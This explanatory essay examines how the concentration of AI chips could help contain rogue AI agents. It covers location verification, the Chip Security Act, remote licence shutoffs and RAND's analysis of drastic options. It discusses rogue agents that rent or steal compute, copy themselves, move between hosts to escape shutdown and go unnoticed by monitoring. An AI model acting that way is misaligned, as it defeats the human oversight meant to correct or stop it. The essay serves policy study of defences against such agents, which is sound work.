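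The company that owns an AI chip may not be the one using it. Four of the five big owners rent some of their chips to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that a company with headquarters in one country may keep its chips in another. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this seems to include ordinary data centres with few AI chips. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, found that only 32 countries have the kind of data centres needed for advanced AI development.

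The AI data center with the most power capacity in November 2026 was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It had 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has presumably grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

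By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. That is few enough sites that a government could send an inspector to each one. The other 56% is at sites Epoch hasn't catalogued, where a rogue agent would have more providers to rent from.

About 24% of the world's AI computing power belongs to owners other than the five big American ones and the Chinese companies. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 24% is about 4 million. Epoch doesn't break out how much of this belongs to small clouds, but they must have much less than 4 million, because sizeable companies such as CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, own much of it. Still, even 1% of the world total would be 171,000 H100-equivalents, 30 times the 5,700 processors that rogue agents could rent for $100 million a year.

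Those 5,700 processors would be about one in every 3,000 worldwide, too few to make any visible difference to national statistics on chips.

These figures exclude gaming cards because Epoch tracks the leading data-centre chips. METR estimated in 2024 that gaming processors provided about a tenth of the computing power available for inference. That share has probably shrunk since, because Stanford HAI finds that data-centre capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, but the number of gaming cards in people's homes has not fallen.

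### Which models fit on which machines

Whether concentration helps to stop an agent depends largely on how much memory its model needs. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter, but people who run them can round the numbers off to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters needs

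1,000,000,000,000 × 4 / 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

and one with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB. The best gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory, and an H100 has 80 GB.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary gaming card |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One good gaming card |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 372 GB | Five H100s, so one eight-processor server |
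| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven H100s, so one eight-processor server |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 19 H100s, so three servers |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. It needs more if an agent reads long documents or if one copy of the model serves many agents at once. Someone could also spread the trillion-parameter model over about 20 gaming cards, or put it in the ordinary memory of a very large desktop computer, but it would usually run much more slowly.

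The table helps show how far control over chips reaches. An agent built on a closed model depends on a few big data centres, where the developer runs the model. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's computing power, and Google and Amazon supply most of Anthropic's. Control over hardware works best for these agents but is also least necessary, since the developer can close the agent's account.

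An agent that runs its own trillion-parameter model needs a single server that costs more than most people's cars. These servers are in data centres, and their owners can disconnect them. But many companies own such servers, so an agent refused by one can try another. An agent that runs a 30-billion-parameter model needs only a graphics card of a kind that millions of people have bought to play games. No government keeps a list of who owns these cards, and few people would want one.

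This would be less of a problem if small models were too weak to be dangerous. For now, they seem too weak to spread unaided. The only open-weight model that finished the sequence in Anthropic's replication tests, GLM-5.2, needs a server.

Running a capable model may not always require several servers. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, does about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released about five months earlier. According to Stanford HAI, Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, or almost 3 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, OLMo needs 16 GB of memory and fits on one gaming card, while Grok 4 would need around 1.4 TB, which takes three servers.

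The gap between open and closed models in general is probably longer than five months. Developers can train a small model to do well on familiar kinds of test question, whereas an agent's work involves long chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil the whole task. Still, the comparison weakens the case for relying on the size of the best models to keep people from running them on home computers.

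Suppose, for illustration, that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 500 GB of memory today would need about 16 GB in five years, so a gaming card could then run a model that now requires a server. If the memory on gaming cards doubled in the meantime, this would take four years. The halving rate is hypothetical, but Sastry and colleagues expect both more efficient models and better consumer hardware to weaken control over hardware.

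They also partly answer this by arguing that better methods let everyone do more with the same chips, so the companies with the most chips should keep the strongest models, and governments can still regulate those companies. Regulating them helps if the danger comes from having a stronger model than everyone else. It doesn't help if an agent can support and copy itself once it reaches some fixed level of ability, because sooner or later a small model will reach that level. Defenders would have better models by then and might be able to use them to contain the agent, but they couldn't contain it by controlling chips.

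### Checking where a chip is

The United States already uses its position in the supply chain to keep advanced chips out of China by requiring export licences, but smugglers evade this requirement. Erich Grunewald, a chip policy researcher, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smugglers usually work through a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. He and a co-author estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors reached China this way in 2024, though they are quite unsure of the number.

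Nvidia calls the known amount of chip diversion "insignificant". It is small compared with 17 million H100-equivalents, but it is about 17 times as many processors as $100 million a year would rent. If rogue agents could buy from the same smugglers, they would need only a small share of the diverted chips.

Location verification is meant to make smuggling harder. The most discussed method uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

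maximum distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a company says that a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within 600 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Heavy network traffic can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method is more likely to raise a false alarm than to clear a smuggled chip. A chip that never replies could be smuggled, broken or sitting in a warehouse, and someone would have to check in person.

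Existing chips can do this. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, supports the method partly because researchers have already demonstrated it on H100s.

Location verification would do little to stop a rogue agent directly, because it doesn't identify a chip's user or show what the chip is being used for. If an agent rented an H100 in Virginia, the chip would pass the check because it is where its owner says it is. Verification could still help indirectly. Fewer chips would end up with people no one can hold accountable, and investigators who had identified a particular processor would have a better idea of whom to contact.

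### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China.

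Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version included the measure but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed had agreed to put it in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

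The bill lets companies choose from several methods, including inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip itself, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The signals are the hardest to evade and, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the cheapest. Sworn statements would add very little, because a shell company that plans to vanish would still sign one. The law's value depends a lot on whether the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed requirements, accepts paperwork.

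Chipmakers would also have to tell the government about suspected diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House version orders a study of further safeguards against misuse and theft.

Nvidia's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. But in December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a product that lets customers monitor their chips and can tell which country the chips are in.

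On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Eastland reports that the rule applies to "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and that the data will be available for US government audits. The announcement came the same week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about smuggling. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggests that the move could ease some lawmakers' concerns. The requirement also makes it hard to believe the claim that tracking is unworkable.

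Neoclouds are a sensible place to start controlling rogue agents, because they rent out the servers that an agent with a large open-weight model would need. However, Nvidia's software seems to be meant for finding missing chips, so a neocloud could pass every audit while renting to an agent whose identity it had never checked.

### Objections to tracking

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location features would create new weaknesses in American chips and in whatever depends on them. This worry is reasonable for any added feature, but its seriousness depends on what the feature can do. A chip that only signs a short reply gives an attacker fairly little to exploit. Software that reports on a whole fleet of chips gives an attacker more, and a remote off switch gives the most.

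Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company or government. If enough of them chose Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose the sales and the information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, predicts the opposite. It argues that without verification the government has to restrict exports broadly, which drives customers to China, and that with verification it could safely allow more. It also says the method protects privacy. This is fairly convincing for the timing method, because a chip's distance from a server doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

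Chips already sold are a harder problem. The House version applies before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip that stays where it is may never need a check. Owners could add the software to many existing chips, but owners who are hiding something won't do so voluntarily.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in each of the next two years, today's chips would make up only a ninth of the total. That would help, but they could still run the same models as today, and rogue agents don't need the newest chips to keep running. As worded, the bill also leaves out chips that never leave the United States, which has the most data centres.

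### Switching chips off from a distance

The Chip Security Act would help find a chip but wouldn't let anyone disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a small security processor on an AI chip that would hold a digitally signed certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if it expired. The idea was speculative at the time, and they warned that nobody had shown it would withstand attack.

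A licence would be much more useful against a rogue agent than a location check, because it would work even if the host refused to help. But it would be slow to take effect unless it expired quickly. If the regulator declined to renew a 30-day licence, the agent's chip would keep running for 15 days on average. A one-day licence would cut that to 12 hours, but a fault at the regulator could then shut down a large part of the world's AI services within a day.

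Before the regulator could disable the right chip, somebody would have to trace the agent to a server. An American or European host would usually disconnect that server when asked, so licences would make the most difference with hosts that ignore such requests. They would not affect agents running on gaming cards unless the rules covered those too. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware to protect people's privacy, and this seems right even though it exempts the agents that are hardest to find.

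They are most worried that somebody else could take control of the switch meant to stop rogue agents. A criminal, a hostile state or a rogue AI could then use it to disable computers that hospitals and power companies rely on.

### RAND's study of last resorts

If an agent had already spread around the world, governments might consider far more drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He assumed an AI far beyond any known agent, one that could function without human maintenance and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government.

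The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics below. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would weaken the pulses. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field's strength tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulses might therefore leave the AI's computers working while wrecking the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

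Vermeer's second option, shutting down the internet, would kill far fewer people but might not work either. One approach is to take control of the companies that carry traffic between networks, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another is to shut down the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are American, so this would be easier. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

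A government could also disconnect cables. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchange points and disconnecting some undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, although there are over 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned, and satellites. Banks, emergency services and factories would also lose connections they need. Each of these approaches would only keep the AI from spreading or coordinating. People would still have to remove it from every machine, and organise that without the internet.

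The third measure is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes it. Both are speculative. Programs that spread by breaking into computers would do some harm themselves, and a hunter/killer AI with enough freedom to succeed might be hard to control. But governments could run the hunter/killer on whole data centres, a big advantage over a rogue AI limited to whatever machines it could find. This is the only one of the three measures that benefits from the concentration of chips.

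Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had spread worldwide, though he considers the software tools somewhat more promising than the others. He also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because there is no good remedy afterward.

His pessimism is justified for the case he studied, but not for every rogue agent. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would be better if officials knew where the AI was. If an agent ran a trillion-parameter model on a few dozen servers, officials would have a limited number of places to search. Worldwide measures become tempting only when an agent runs on too many small machines for anyone to list, which is also when a pulse or an internet shutdown would do the most damage to ordinary people.

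Officials would also need to know who was behind an attack before choosing any of these measures. This was one of the main things participants needed to find out in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which they played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Officials would struggle to justify having cut another country's cables if the attack turned out to come from an American company's agents.

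### A large target for intruders

Concentration also creates risks. A rogue agent that got into the systems of one of the largest owners would find more computing power than it could ever rent. If it quietly took control of a thousandth of Google's chips, it would have the equivalent of 5,000 H100s without having to earn any money.

Such a theft could be hard to notice. Sastry and colleagues suggest that owners could detect intruders by monitoring energy and computing use. That might work for a small company with ten servers, where one extra busy server raises the electricity bill by a tenth. But at New Carlisle, a server drawing 10 kilowatts uses about a hundred-thousandth of the site's power, so the owner would have to compare each machine's work with records of who was supposed to be using it.

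Big companies have larger security teams than small hosts and can disconnect an intruder from thousands of machines at once. Concentration makes it easier to shut agents down once somebody has noticed what they are doing, but it also makes the period before that more dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in supports both points, because OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing but only days to shut most of them down.

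### Power over everyone else

The same concentration gives a few companies and governments a great deal of power over people unconnected to rogue agents. Five companies could refuse to serve a political movement, a competitor or a whole country. Because all five are American, the US government could also order them to. According to ITU, more than 150 countries have no data centres suitable for advanced AI, so their companies and public services have to rent computing power abroad from providers that might cut them off.

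Sastry and colleagues warn that governments might use control over chips to suppress dissent, and that companies might use regulation to keep competitors out. For instance, an AI company could campaign for strict limits on who may own a server with eight processors, presenting them as a precaution against rogue agents while using them to eliminate several smaller competitors. Its motive would be harder to judge if the limits were also a good precaution.

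One protection would be to require several parties to approve any remote shutdown. Sastry and colleagues propose something similar for large training runs, where chips would start only after each party had signed. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to open. If a court, a regulator and an independent auditor all had to sign before anyone could disable a chip, the shutdown power would be much harder to abuse. But if each took four hours and they acted one after another, the agent would have 12 hours to move to another machine. The delay could be reduced by letting the regulator immediately suspend a few chips for a day on its own, and requiring the other signatures only for anything larger or longer.
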